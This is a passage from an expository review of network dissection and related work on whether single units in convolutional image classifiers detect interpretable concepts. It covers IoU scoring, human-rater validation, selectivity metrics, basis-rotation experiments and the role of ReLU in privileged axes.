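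The third bias concerns concepts that several units represent together. If four units were each active on a different part of a car, the method might give each of them the label "car" with a low score, or give none of them that label.

A smaller, mechanical problem is that the mask can be a few pixels out of place. The enlargement step places each activation at the center of the unit's receptive field, but the unit may respond most to something away from the center. This error lowers the overlap score most for small objects.

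These four biases should mainly cause the method to miss or underrate interpretable units. The last one affects comparisons between networks. A layer with more units has more chances to match different concepts, so the number of unique detectors may favour large networks. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units, whereas the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048. Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units removes this advantage but tends to give large layers a lower ratio, because the list of concepts is finite and units often duplicate each other. Zhou and colleagues report both figures and prefer the plain count because it better reflects the variety of concepts that a layer covers.

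### The 2020 version

With Broden, a unit can be scored only on images in which people have outlined the concepts. In the 2020 version of the method, Bau and colleagues replaced these outlines with the output of a separate segmentation network, trained on ADE20K to mark objects, parts and materials in any picture. A program still labels the colours.

For each concept *c*, the segmentation network gives an answer *s<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *p*) for every image *x* and position *p*, which is 1 if it finds the concept there and 0 if not. The score for unit *u* is the same ratio as before, written as probabilities over all images and positions:

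$$\text{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{P_{x,p}\big[s_c(x,p)=1\ \text{and}\ a_u(x,p)>t_u\big]}{P_{x,p}\big[s_c(x,p)=1\ \text{or}\ a_u(x,p)>t_u\big]}$$

With this change, every image has labels of every kind, so the sums no longer need to leave out images without labels from the right category. Researchers can also choose the images freely. Bau and colleagues tested a VGG-16 scene classifier on validation images from Places365, the collection it was trained to classify, and applied the same method to pictures generated by another network, for which no human outlines existed.

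The list of concepts grew to 1,825, mostly because Bau and colleagues added four parts for each object class: the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around the object. With 335 object classes, this makes 1,340 of the 1,452 parts, leaving about 112 with names of their own. The list also has 25 materials and 11 colours. The objects, parts, materials and colours add up to 1,823, two fewer than the stated total, and the paper does not explain the difference. The new list is longer than Broden's, but it has no scenes or textures. The added halves can describe a unit that responds only to, say, the upper half of a bed, which Broden might have labelled poorly.

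The 2020 version also changed the activation threshold from 0.5% of positions to 1%, but kept the cut-off for a match at 0.04. For the concept that covers 2% of the pixels, this raises the highest possible IoU from 0.25 to 0.5. A unit can now match with only about 12% of its active area on the concept, compared with 19% before, while covering about 6% of the concept instead of 5%. Detector counts from the two versions would therefore not be comparable even if the images and concepts were the same.

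The segmentation network also makes many mistakes. Bau and colleagues report that its average IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. If a unit's active region exactly matched the outlines a person would draw for some object, its score would equal the segmentation network's own IoU for that object, which averages 23.4%. A low score may therefore reflect an error by the segmentation network rather than by the unit.

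Errors can also raise a score. If the segmentation network tends to label some other object as a bed, and the unit is also active on that object, the method counts the overlap as agreement. This could well happen, since both networks learned from photographs of scenes and may confuse the same objects. Checking a sample of the labels against human outlines would show how often this happens.

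## Testing the labels against human raters and classification accuracy

A unit can pass the 0.04 cut-off while missing most examples of its concept, so researchers have tested the labels in other ways. They have asked people whether a label describes the image patches that activate the unit most, and they have used the unit's activity to predict whether an image contains the labeled object.

### Asking people whether a label fits

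In 2017, Bau and colleagues asked workers, again on Amazon Mechanical Turk, to judge descriptions of units in AlexNet trained on Places205. For each description, a worker saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted and voted yes or no on whether the word or short phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases were network dissection labels, and others were descriptions people had written for the same units in the 2014 labelling study. Zhou and colleagues explain that they mixed the two at random and did not tell the workers where a phrase came from.

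The comparison covered only units that people could interpret. Workers first judged whether each unit's human-written description was valid, and the researchers dropped units whose descriptions failed. A second group of workers then rated the remaining descriptions, and the human figures below come from their ratings.

| Layer | Units rated | Human descriptions approved | Dissection labels approved | Approved dissection labels, as a share of all units |
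|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 22% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 28% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 35% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 40% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 54% |

The last column multiplies the approval rate by the share of units rated. The result is a lower limit, because a unit whose human description failed may still have had a good automatic label. If all 62 dropped conv5 units had good labels, the conv5 figure would be 78% instead of 54%.

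This way of choosing units favours the human descriptions, because they had all passed one vote before the comparison. Even so, the second group rejected 9% of them at conv5 and 24% at conv2, so a yes or no vote on 15 patches is a fairly noisy measurement. Some of the dissection labels may also have been rejected because of this noise.

Approval also depended on the type of concept. These are the figures for conv5:

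| Type of concept | Units | Human descriptions approved | Dissection labels approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |

For scenes, the automatic labels did slightly better than the human ones, but the difference was only one unit out of 21. For textures, workers accepted the human description for 22 of the 23 units and the dissection label for only nine, so many of the units evidently had a theme that the method failed to name. This may be because the method scores textures only on images that have texture labels, while the patches that workers saw could come from any kind of photograph.

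The labels are weakest at conv1, where each AlexNet filter covers just 11 by 11 pixels, enough for an edge or a spot of colour but rarely an object. Bau and colleagues say that Broden's colours and textures match good interpretations for only a minority of the units there. Workers approved 44% of the dissection labels for colour units at conv1 and 26% for texture units. People found these textures hard to describe too, since workers approved only 68% of the human descriptions. The labels therefore do poorly at conv1 both because the vocabulary is limited and because the patterns are hard to put into words.

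A worker can approve a label even when another would describe the unit better. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the method assigned "crosswalk"; for another, they wrote "windows" and it assigned "chequered". A patch of a pedestrian crossing fits both "horizontal lines" and "crosswalk", so a worker who saw one label at a time could reasonably have approved both.

The votes also don't show whether an IoU of 0.04 is a sensible cut-off, because the published results break them down by layer and type of concept but not by IoU. Like the 2014 precision score, the votes cover only a unit's strongest responses.

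### Using a unit to sort images

Measuring how many images of an object a unit misses requires looking at all the images of that object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, did this for AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded how strongly each of these activated 233 conv5 units and nearly 5,000 units in the first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7.

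They compared several measures of how well a unit's activity singles out one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For any class and any activation threshold, the hit rate is the share of the class's images above the threshold, and the specificity is the share of all other images below it. The two combine into a measure called informedness:

$$\text{informedness}=\text{hit rate}+\text{specificity}-1$$

Informedness is 0 for a unit that cannot distinguish a class from the rest and 1 for a perfect detector. For each unit, Gale and colleagues chose the class and threshold that gave the highest informedness. In a stricter test, they counted how many images of a class activated the unit more than any image from another class did.

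The measures gave very different results. In fc7, 14 units had a precision above 90%, meaning that over 90% of the 60 images that activated them most came from one class. But the best result on the stricter test was only 8%, from a unit with 97% precision for monarch butterflies. At least one photograph of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch photographs did. The fc6 butterfly unit with 98% precision, described earlier, had zero activation for 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs.

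The highest informedness of any unit was 0.91, again for monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the photographs above this unit's threshold nevertheless showed something else. That figure looks slightly too high, because an informedness of 0.91 means that at most about 9% of the other photographs passed the threshold. That is some 65,000 images against 1,241 monarchs, or 98% of the photographs above the threshold. Either way, monarchs make up only 0.17% of all the photographs, so even a small error rate on the rest produces far more false alarms than hits.

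None of this tests network dissection directly, because fc6 and fc7 have no grid and the method cannot label their units. To test it directly, Gale and colleagues took units that the MIT group had already labelled "bus" and that had the highest IoU for buses in their networks. ImageNet has three classes of bus, which made the units easy to check. Buses made up none of the top 60 images for the unit from a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. For networks trained on Places365, they made up 27% for the GoogLeNet unit and 53% for the VGG-16 unit. All three units fell short of the 75% that Zhou and colleagues had required of a detector in 2014. The units still responded more to buses than to other things. The VGG-16 unit's average activation was 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for everything else.

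Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, and that some units respond instead to unknown features weakly correlated with an object.

### How strict the test was

Measuring precision on ImageNet classes can understate how selective a unit is, because a class can be much narrower than the concept a person would name. A unit that responded equally to all dogs would have low precision for every breed. Gale and colleagues' data contain a likely example. They generated images that strongly activated a conv5 unit, and people who looked at them named the theme as "dogs", but the photograph that activated the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever. Monarch butterflies form a single class with a very distinctive appearance, which may be why they often appear among the most selective units.

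Because ImageNet gives each image only one label, correct detections can also be counted as false alarms. A street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as containing no bus even if one is visible. The bus units' true precision could therefore be higher than reported, though probably not by enough to make the unit that scored zero a good bus detector.

The strictest measure is too demanding for almost any unit. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, applied it to AlexNet's output units, each trained to recognize one class. The goldfinch unit was among the best, but only 8.4% of goldfinch photographs activated it more than every photograph of anything else did. The figure rose to 95.2% after the network's final step, which compares all 1,000 outputs and turns them into probabilities. Gale and colleagues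 accept that the measure is too narrow, since almost all goldfinch photographs activated the unit more than most other photographs did. The best fc7 unit's 8% is therefore close to what a unit explicitly trained on a class can achieve before that final step.

Measures based on average activation, by contrast, can overstate how selective a unit is. One index divides the difference between a unit's mean activation for a class and its mean for everything else by the sum of the two means. It exceeded 0.9 for 1,487 of the 2,239 fc7 units that the 2020 study examined. But in the 2019 data, the fc7 units scored 0.85 on average for their best class and 0.83 for their second best, so a high score hardly indicates that a unit prefers one class. A unit that activates for only one photograph gets a perfect score. This index and precision diverged in a small ResNet trained to increase the index, and *Selectivity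 considered harmful* (2020) gives a similar explanation, that rarely active units can score well on the index without becoming precise.

Researchers who compare networks with the brain still rely on average responses. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* uses a measure that divides the difference in means by the spread of the activations. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* calls a unit face-selective if its response to faces is significantly greater than its response to every other category. A unit can pass such a test even when any threshold on its response would misclassify many individual images.

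The 2020 study also asked people to view panels of 100 generated images for each unit and say whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the viewers said yes for only 4.3% of the conv5 units, whereas the MIT group's Mechanical Turk workers had validated descriptions for 76% of the conv5 units in the Places network. The two shares measure different things. Gale and colleagues told people to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, and they used synthetic images and a network trained on objects. Their viewers also had to find a theme rather than approve a suggested one.

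### The airplane unit

Bau and colleagues obtained a much better result in 2020 with unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. The training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane", and photographs of those places do not always show an airplane. The unit's IoU with airplanes was 9.0%, above the cut-off but not high.

The group then used the unit as a classifier on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not been trained on. They labeled an image an airplane if the unit's highest activation in it exceeded 23.4. This rule separated the classes "airliner" and "warplane" from all others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on airplane images and the accuracy on all other images, so guessing gives 50% no matter how rare airplanes are.

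A unit can do this even with a low IoU. For example, a unit active only at the centre of every bed would have a low IoU but could still recognise beds. ImageNet may also make the task easier, because its photographs usually centre on one object, while an airplane in a scene can be small and far away.

The same paper contains a weaker example from a network that generates pictures of kitchens. A threshold on a unit matched to windows predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated picture would have a large window. The label was therefore informative about the unit, but the network often produced large windows without activating it. Bau and colleagues suggest that other units could produce those windows.

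### How one unit can pass and fail

The airplane result and the criticism by Gale and colleagues can both be right. Suppose a unit responds to airplanes, and 200 of 100,000 images show one, the same proportion as two classes in 1,000. The table gives invented counts for this unit at a loose threshold and a strict one. The counts at the loose threshold cover all the images and a sample in which half the images show airplanes. Only 60 images pass the strict threshold.

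| | Loose threshold, all images | Loose threshold, equal numbers | Strict threshold, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes above the threshold (hits) | 170 | 170 | 57 |
| Airplanes below it (misses) | 30 | 30 | 143 |
| Other images above it (false alarms) | 9,980 | 20 | 3 |
| Other images below it | 89,820 | 180 | 99,797 |
| Hit rate | 85% | 85% | 28.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 64% |
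| Airplanes among images above the threshold | 1.7% | 89% | 95% |

At the strict threshold, the unit is an excellent detector by the 2014 standard, because 57 of its 60 top images show airplanes, but it misses most of the airplanes. At the loose threshold, it finds 85% of them. Balanced accuracy is the same in the first two columns because it depends only on the error rate within each group. When the other images outnumber airplanes 499 to one, the share of airplanes among the images above the threshold falls from 89% to 1.7%, even though the unit behaves the same way.

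The real results can be converted in the same way, since balanced accuracy equals (1 + informedness)/2. The AlexNet unit that Gale and colleagues rejected has an informedness of 0.91 for monarch butterflies, so its balanced accuracy is 95.5%, well above the 85.6% that makes the airplane unit look good. If the airplane unit's hit rate and specificity were both 85.6%, about 99% of the images above its threshold across all of ImageNet would not show an airplane.

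Gale and colleagues acknowledge that whether to call such a unit a "detector" is partly a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable requires a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At the thresholds in the table, the invented unit meets this standard only on the sample with equal numbers of images with and without airplanes. A realistic collection of photographs contains far more images without airplanes than with them, so a person relying on this unit alone would either miss most airplanes or have to check thousands of false alarms.

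## Rotating the basis of a layer

Human ratings and classification tests measure how well a label fits a unit, but not whether units are the right things to label. A layer's units define one of infinitely many sets of perpendicular axes in its activation space. If randomly chosen axes matched concepts as often as the units do, we could conclude from the label "lamp" that the layer represents lamps, but not that the unit is special.

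Szegedy and colleagues took this view in 2013, after comparing top images by eye. They pointed to similar findings for word vectors, the lists of numbers that some language systems use to represent words. Directions in the space of these vectors capture relations between words, but the vectors are stable only up to a rotation, so a single coordinate is unlikely to mean anything.

Network dissection can score any direction, not just the units, on the whole of Broden, so Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison quantitatively. They considered two explanations for interpretable units. The first is that most directions in the space match interpretable concepts, and the units are just the directions researchers happen to examine. Rotating the axes would then change which concepts they match, but not how many. The second is that interpretable directions are rare, and training converges to a special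 basis that aligns concepts with units. Rotating the axes should then reduce the number of matched concepts. Bau and colleagues treated the first explanation as the default because of the 2013 result.

### The experiment step by step

The group started with conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205. The layer's output on image *x*, written *f*(*x*), has 256 numbers at each position.

*Network Dissection* generated a random rotation by filling a 256 by 256 matrix *A* with independent random numbers from a normal distribution and applying the Gram–Schmidt procedure. Gram–Schmidt takes the columns of *A* one at a time, subtracts the part of each that lies along the columns already processed, and scales what remains to length 1. This factorises *A* as *QR*, where *Q* is orthogonal and *R* is triangular with positive numbers on its diagonal. Because the normal distribution has no preferred direction,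 *Q* is a uniform draw from SO(256), the set of all rotations of 256-dimensional space, which excludes reflections.

They then replaced *f*(*x*) with *Qf*(*x*). At each position *p*, the new axis *k* has the value

$$r_k(p)=\sum_{j=1}^{256}Q_{kj}\,a_j(p)$$

Each new activation map is therefore a weighted sum of the 256 original maps. The group scored the new maps the same way it had scored the units.

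An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths and angles, so it changes only the choice of axes. An arbitrary matrix could have stretched some directions and almost flattened others, which would have made a fall in the count hard to interpret.

Bau and colleagues also tested partial rotations, written *Q*<sup>α</sup> with α between 0 and 1. In two dimensions, if *Q* turns the plane by 80 degrees, *Q*<sup>0.5</sup> turns it by 40. A rotation of 256-dimensional space consists of turns in 128 separate planes, each by its own angle, and *Q*<sup>α</sup> multiplies all these angles by α. The Schur decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, finds the planes. As α rises from 0 to 1, the axes move along the shortest path from the unit basis to the fully rotated one.

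### Why the rotation loses nothing

Let *g* stand for the rest of the network, so that the whole network computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). For the rotated output *r* = *Qf*(*x*), define a new upper network *g*′(*r*) = *g*(*Q*<sup>T</sup>*r*), where *Q*<sup>T</sup> is the transpose of *Q*. The transpose of a rotation undoes it, so

$$g'(Qf(x))=g(Q^{T}Qf(x))=g(f(x))$$

The new network gives the same output as the original for every image, so any change in the number of detectors must come only from rotating the axes.

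This algebra shows that a suitable upper network exists, but not that training would find one. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it would, using an AlexNet trained to 50.3% accuracy on Places365. They froze the layers up to pool5, reset the three fully connected layers to random weights and retrained them, once on the original pool5 output and once on a randomly rotated version. Accuracy reached 51.9% on the original features and 51.7% on the rotated ones. The extra training improved accuracy in both cases, and a difference of 0.2 percentage points between two training runs is too small to interpret.

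### Fewer detectors after rotation

The number of unique detectors in conv5 fell progressively as the degree of rotation, α, increased, and was 80% lower after a full rotation. Bau and colleagues concluded that a network's ability to classify neither requires interpretability nor inevitably produces it, since two networks with identical outputs can have very different numbers of detectors.

In their longer paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors. The Places365 network lost more, which they attribute to its having more detectors before the rotation.

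They also picked five concepts and compared the best unit for each with the best of the rotated axes. For most of the five, the unit had the higher IoU and more consistent top patches. In the exception, the random mix described earlier looked like a head detector despite its lower IoU. Such directions help explain the 2013 result, which was based only on top images.

### How mixing units destroys a match

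With only two units, a rotation does surprisingly little damage. Suppose one unit responds to lamps and the other to dogs, with a value of about 10 where its concept is present and 0 elsewhere. A turn of 45 degrees replaces them with a sum axis and a difference axis:

| Position shows | Lamp unit | Dog unit | Sum axis, (lamp + dog)/√2 | Difference axis, (dog − lamp)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a lamp | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
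| a dog | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum axis mixes dogs and lamps, but the difference axis still picks out dogs, because its values for lamps are strongly negative and network dissection uses only the highest values.

If lamps and dogs each cover 0.5% of the positions, each original unit has an IoU of 1 with its concept, because its active region also covers 0.5%. The difference axis keeps an IoU of 1 with dogs. The sum axis is high on 1% of the positions, so only half of them can exceed its threshold. If that half is split evenly between lamps and dogs, the axis has an IoU of 0.25/(0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25) = 0.33 with either concept, far above the cut-off of 0.04. The layer therefore still has two detectors. They count as two unique detectors if the sum axis fits lamps slightly better than dogs, and as one if it fits dogs slightly better.

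A random rotation of conv5 mixes 256 units instead of two. Every row of *Q* has length 1, so the squares of its 256 weights add up to 1 and average 1/256. A typical weight is therefore about 1/16 in size, and about half are negative. A lamp unit that outputs 10 on a lamp adds or subtracts only about 0.6 on a typical new axis.

The other 255 units also contribute. If each varies across positions with a standard deviation of 1, their weighted sum also has a standard deviation of about 1, since 255 × (1/16)² ≈ 1. A lamp therefore shifts the value along the new axis by less than the variation caused by everything else in the images.

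A sum of so many small contributions roughly follows a normal distribution, so the threshold for the top 0.5% is about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Even when the lamp unit's weight is positive, a shift of 0.6 standard deviations puts only about 2.5% of the lamp positions above the threshold. If lamps cover 0.5% of the positions, the IoU is about 0.013. The original unit, with a value of 10 on lamps and little elsewhere, would have an IoU close to 1.

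Some matches may survive the rotation by chance. Among 256 new axes, the largest weight on the lamp unit will typically be about 0.18, nearly three times the usual size. A lamp adds 1.8 to the value on that axis, and the IoU is about 0.10, high enough to count as a detector. If the lamp unit output only 5 on lamps, the best axis would have an IoU of about 0.02, which is too low. These figures are invented, and real activations are neither independent nor normally distributed, but the example suggests why a full rotation removed most of the unique detectors rather than all of them.

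They also fit the gradual fall with α. The angles of a large random rotation are spread almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees. Averaging the cosines of the reduced angles shows that a partly rotated axis keeps a weight of sin(πα)/(πα) on its original unit, or about 0.90 at α = 0.25, 0.64 at α = 0.5 and 0.30 at α = 0.75. A very selective unit could therefore keep its label halfway through the rotation, while a unit with an IoU just above 0.04 could lose it almost immediately.

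### Why ReLU treats the unit axes differently

The 2017 experiment found that the unit axes are special but did not explain why. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation based on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the step that replaces negative sums with zero. ReLU applies σ(*z*) = max(0, *z*) to each unit separately.

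Their question was which changes of axes can pass through such a step. Suppose we apply an invertible matrix *A* to the sums before the step. If some other invertible matrix *B* has the same effect after it, so that

$$\sigma(Az)=B\,\sigma(z)\quad\text{for every } z$$

then the next layer can undo the change by absorbing the inverse of *B* into its own weights. Godfrey and colleagues call the set of all such matrices *A* the intertwiner group of the activation function, the general name for σ.

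For ReLU, the group contains only permutations of the units combined with positive rescalings. Both qualify because reordering the units before or after setting negative values to zero gives the same list, and max(0, *cz*) = *c* max(0, *z*) for any positive *c*.

The 45-degree rotation from the lamp and dog example fails. If the sums are (3, −3), rotating first gives (0, −4.2), and ReLU erases the negative value, leaving (0, 0). Applying ReLU first gives (3, 0), so the matrix *B* would have to send (3, 0) to (0, 0). But every matrix also sends (0, 0) to (0, 0), so *B* would not be invertible.

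Godfrey and colleagues prove that this group consists of exactly those matrices that map the set of positive unit axes to itself. They also prove that any finite set of rays that the whole group maps to itself must lie along the unit axes, in the positive or negative direction. With ReLU, the unit axes are therefore the only special axes. If a layer has no activation function, every invertible matrix belongs to its group and no axes are special.

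The theorem identifies which axes can be special, but does not explain why training would align them with concepts such as lamps or dogs. A plausible reason is that ReLU lets a unit filter out weak evidence. A unit with a negative constant outputs zero until its weighted sum is large enough, and the network can apply this cut-off directly to a concept only if some unit's axis points towards it. Godfrey and colleagues present the theorem as a potential justification for studying single units. Their theory does not cover the effects of the training algorithm or of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

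### Rotating before the ReLU

The theory predicts that a rotation before the ReLU does lasting harm, unlike the rotation of finished features in the MIT experiment. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on Myrtle CNN, a five-layer network with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They changed the sums in one layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes (epochs) through the training data. Over ten trials, random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random permutations with positive rescaling, which the later layers can undo.

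Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, ran a harsher version of this experiment on a Myrtle CNN that had reached 92% accuracy. They rotated the sums in the first layer, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network. Retraining did not restore the accuracy, and the drop in accuracy grew with depth. It was similar to the drop from leaving the same layers at random weights. Rotating only one layer at a time also raised the error significantly.

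These results are consistent with the 51.7% that the MIT group obtained on rotated features. The group rotated pool5, after the ReLU and pooling, and the next operation was the weighted sum in fc6, whose weights can compensate for any rotation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ReLU acted on the rotated sums and discarded information before a later layer could reverse the rotation. The basis therefore affects how well a network can compute features, even though a later layer can use the finished features in any basis.

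### Networks without a final ReLU

If the unit axes are special because of ReLU, rotating them should not reduce the number of detectors in a network without ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on three networks trained on ImageNet, using the same images and thresholds as the 2017 study.

The first network was a standard ResNet-50, in which each block adds its input to its output and applies ReLU to the sum. For the second, they removed the ReLU after this addition but kept those inside the blocks. It still classified well, with an accuracy of 76.1%. The third was a ConvNeXt of comparable design, a newer convolutional network with no activation function after the addition. In each network, they rotated the output of a block and measured what fraction of the axes were concept detectors.

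| Network | Step after the addition | Detectors in the unit basis | Change as the axes rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | the most | fall |
| ResNet-50, modified | none | far fewer | roughly constant |
| ConvNeXt | none | far fewer | rise |

The standard ResNet-50 reproduced the AlexNet result in a much deeper network. In the version without the ReLU, one basis was about as good as another, as the theory predicts for a layer without special axes. Removing the ReLU also left far fewer detectors, even in the unit basis, rather than spreading the same number over all directions.

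The comparison between the two ResNets is more informative than the comparison with ConvNeXt, which differs from them in many other ways. But the ResNets' training procedures may also have differed, because Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves, for 88 epochs, and used existing weights for the standard one.

The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain. If all axes were equivalent, rotation should change nothing on average. A rise means that the unit axes still differ from random axes, but by matching concepts less often. Godfrey and colleagues found a similar rise in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50, and they call it surprising.

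One possible cause is what they counted. The fraction of axes that are detectors includes duplicates, whereas the MIT group counted unique concepts. If the layer's activations vary much more along one direction than along the rest, and that direction matches a concept, a rotation spreads it over many axes, several of which could receive the same label. The fraction would then rise without the layer matching more concepts. Alternatively, something other than the activation function may favour certain axes. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, mention Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts each coordinate separately and may therefore encourage features to align with the axes.

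Other evidence also points to activation functions. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) found that activations tend to align with the axes that an activation function favours. These need not be the unit axes, because a different activation function can favour different axes. On this account, researchers find concepts on single units because the usual functions act on each unit separately.

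### Whether different networks find the same axes

If training converges to a special basis, two networks trained from different random weights might converge to the same one. Brown and colleagues tested this by reordering the units of one network to match those of another as closely as possible and measuring how well the pairs agreed. The agreement was far from perfect and hardly changed when they made a small ResNet up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower between two trained networks than between two networks with random weights. They conclude that the choice of basis matters but that training does not lead to a unique one.

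Studies that use a different baseline give a more favourable result. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) paired units between layers of different sizes by allowing one unit to be divided among several partners. They found that the responses of single units in deep layers correspond across networks better than chance. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, a conference abstract by Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), reports consistent axes across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brains.

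These findings are compatible. Brown and colleagues show that the units of two networks are far from being the same set in a different order, while the other studies show that units agree more across networks than they would if each network's axes were arbitrary. Neither result depends on whether a person can name what the units respond to.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether these axes improve performance. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, 100 AlexNets and 80 Myrtle CNNs, while pushing one layer of each towards or away from the axes of a reference network. In every layer they tested, the networks pushed towards the reference were significantly more accurate, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

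This result fits the idea that some axes work better with ReLU, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the axes. Its alignment measure also reflects the overall arrangement of the activations, which stays the same when the axes rotate. Pushing a network away from the reference may therefore have damaged useful features as well as rotating them. A better control would keep the arrangement fixed and change only the axes.

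### Random directions are a weak comparison

The rotation experiment refutes the claim that any direction detects concepts as well as a unit does, at least for AlexNet's conv5 and the standard ResNet-50 as measured with Broden. It does not show that units are the best directions. Concepts could lie along particular directions that are neither the unit axes nor random. Units would then do better than random axes if they were closer to those directions, and a search for the right directions would do better than both. Neither hypothesis that Bau and colleagues compared describes this case.

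*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gives direct evidence that some directions are more interpretable than single units. It found directions with K-means, which groups similar activation vectors into clusters, and with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few features at a time. Directions from both methods scored higher than the units on the study's own interpretability index, and K-means did better than the autoencoder. Because the index doesn't measure overlap with Broden, these scores can't be compared directly with counts of detectors.

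de Varda and colleagues measured both sides of the gap in 12 language models. They rotated a model's axes and tested how well single axes matched single units in another model. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a full random rotation, and the drop, though small, appeared in all 12 pairs. They then trained a rotation to make the match as good as possible. Across their tests, which also covered brain recordings and linguistic features, the original units almost always fell between the random rotation and the trained one, well short of the best. They call such axes "partially canonical". An equivalent test with network dissection would search for the rotation with the most unique detectors, whereas the MIT group tried only random ones.

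The fall of 80% also depends on the IoU cut-off of 0.04. An axis whose IoU drops from 0.05 to 0.03 stops being a detector, while one that drops from 0.30 to 0.05 remains one. The percentage measures how many concepts lost all their detectors, not the average loss of overlap. If many units in a layer are just above the cut-off, a small loss of overlap would greatly reduce the count. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because the ranking of networks stays the same at other cut-offs.

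Broden's list of concepts also limits the result. In the example with two units, the sum axis responds consistently to anything that is either a lamp or a dog, and it scores poorly only because Broden has no label for that combination. The gaps in the list affect units too, so they exaggerate the fall only if unlabelled concepts are more common on rotated axes than on units. The experiment shows that AlexNet's units match Broden's categories, which come from everyday words, better than random mixtures of units do, but it doesn't measure how many other regularities either set of axes contains.

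## Comparing layers, architectures and training datasets

The rotation experiments changed only the axes of a trained network. The MIT group also used network dissection to compare the layers of one network and to compare existing networks with each other. Comparing existing networks can show that one has more unique detectors than another, but not why, because the networks usually differ in several ways at once.

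### From colours to objects in AlexNet

In AlexNet trained on Places205, the early layers mostly contain units for colours and textures, and the later ones mostly contain units for objects. Zhou and colleagues give these numbers of units in their longer paper:

| Type of concept | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
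| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Units counted | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

The table includes only units whose human-written description had passed a vote, so a unit could count even if its automatic label was poor.

Because the layers differ in size, shares are easier to compare than counts. Colour units make up 38% of conv1 and 5% of conv5, while object units rise from 2% to 45%. The largest jump in objects comes between conv2 and conv3, from 9% to 28%. Conv5 has slightly fewer object units than conv4, but it also has 128 fewer units in total, so the share of object units rises from 33% to 45%. Texture units make up 17% to 21% of each of the first four layers and 9% of conv5.

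Using automatic labels, Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominate conv1 and conv2 and that more objects and parts appear in conv5. The workers' labels showed the same trend in 2014. The AlexNet trained on Places had more detectors for high-level concepts than the one trained on ImageNet.

### The last layers of VGG-16

The 2020 analysis of VGG-16, trained on Places365, allows a cleaner comparison. Its layers conv5_1 and conv5_3 are two steps apart but have the same number of units, 512, and the same 14 by 14 grid. Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts each layer matched:

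| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Of the 13 convolutional layers, conv5_3 matches the most object classes and conv5_1 the most parts. The number of object classes nearly doubles from conv5_1 to conv5_3, and neither the number of units nor the resolution can explain this, since both stay the same. The fall in parts is much less certain, because it amounts to three concepts and a slightly different cut-off might remove it.

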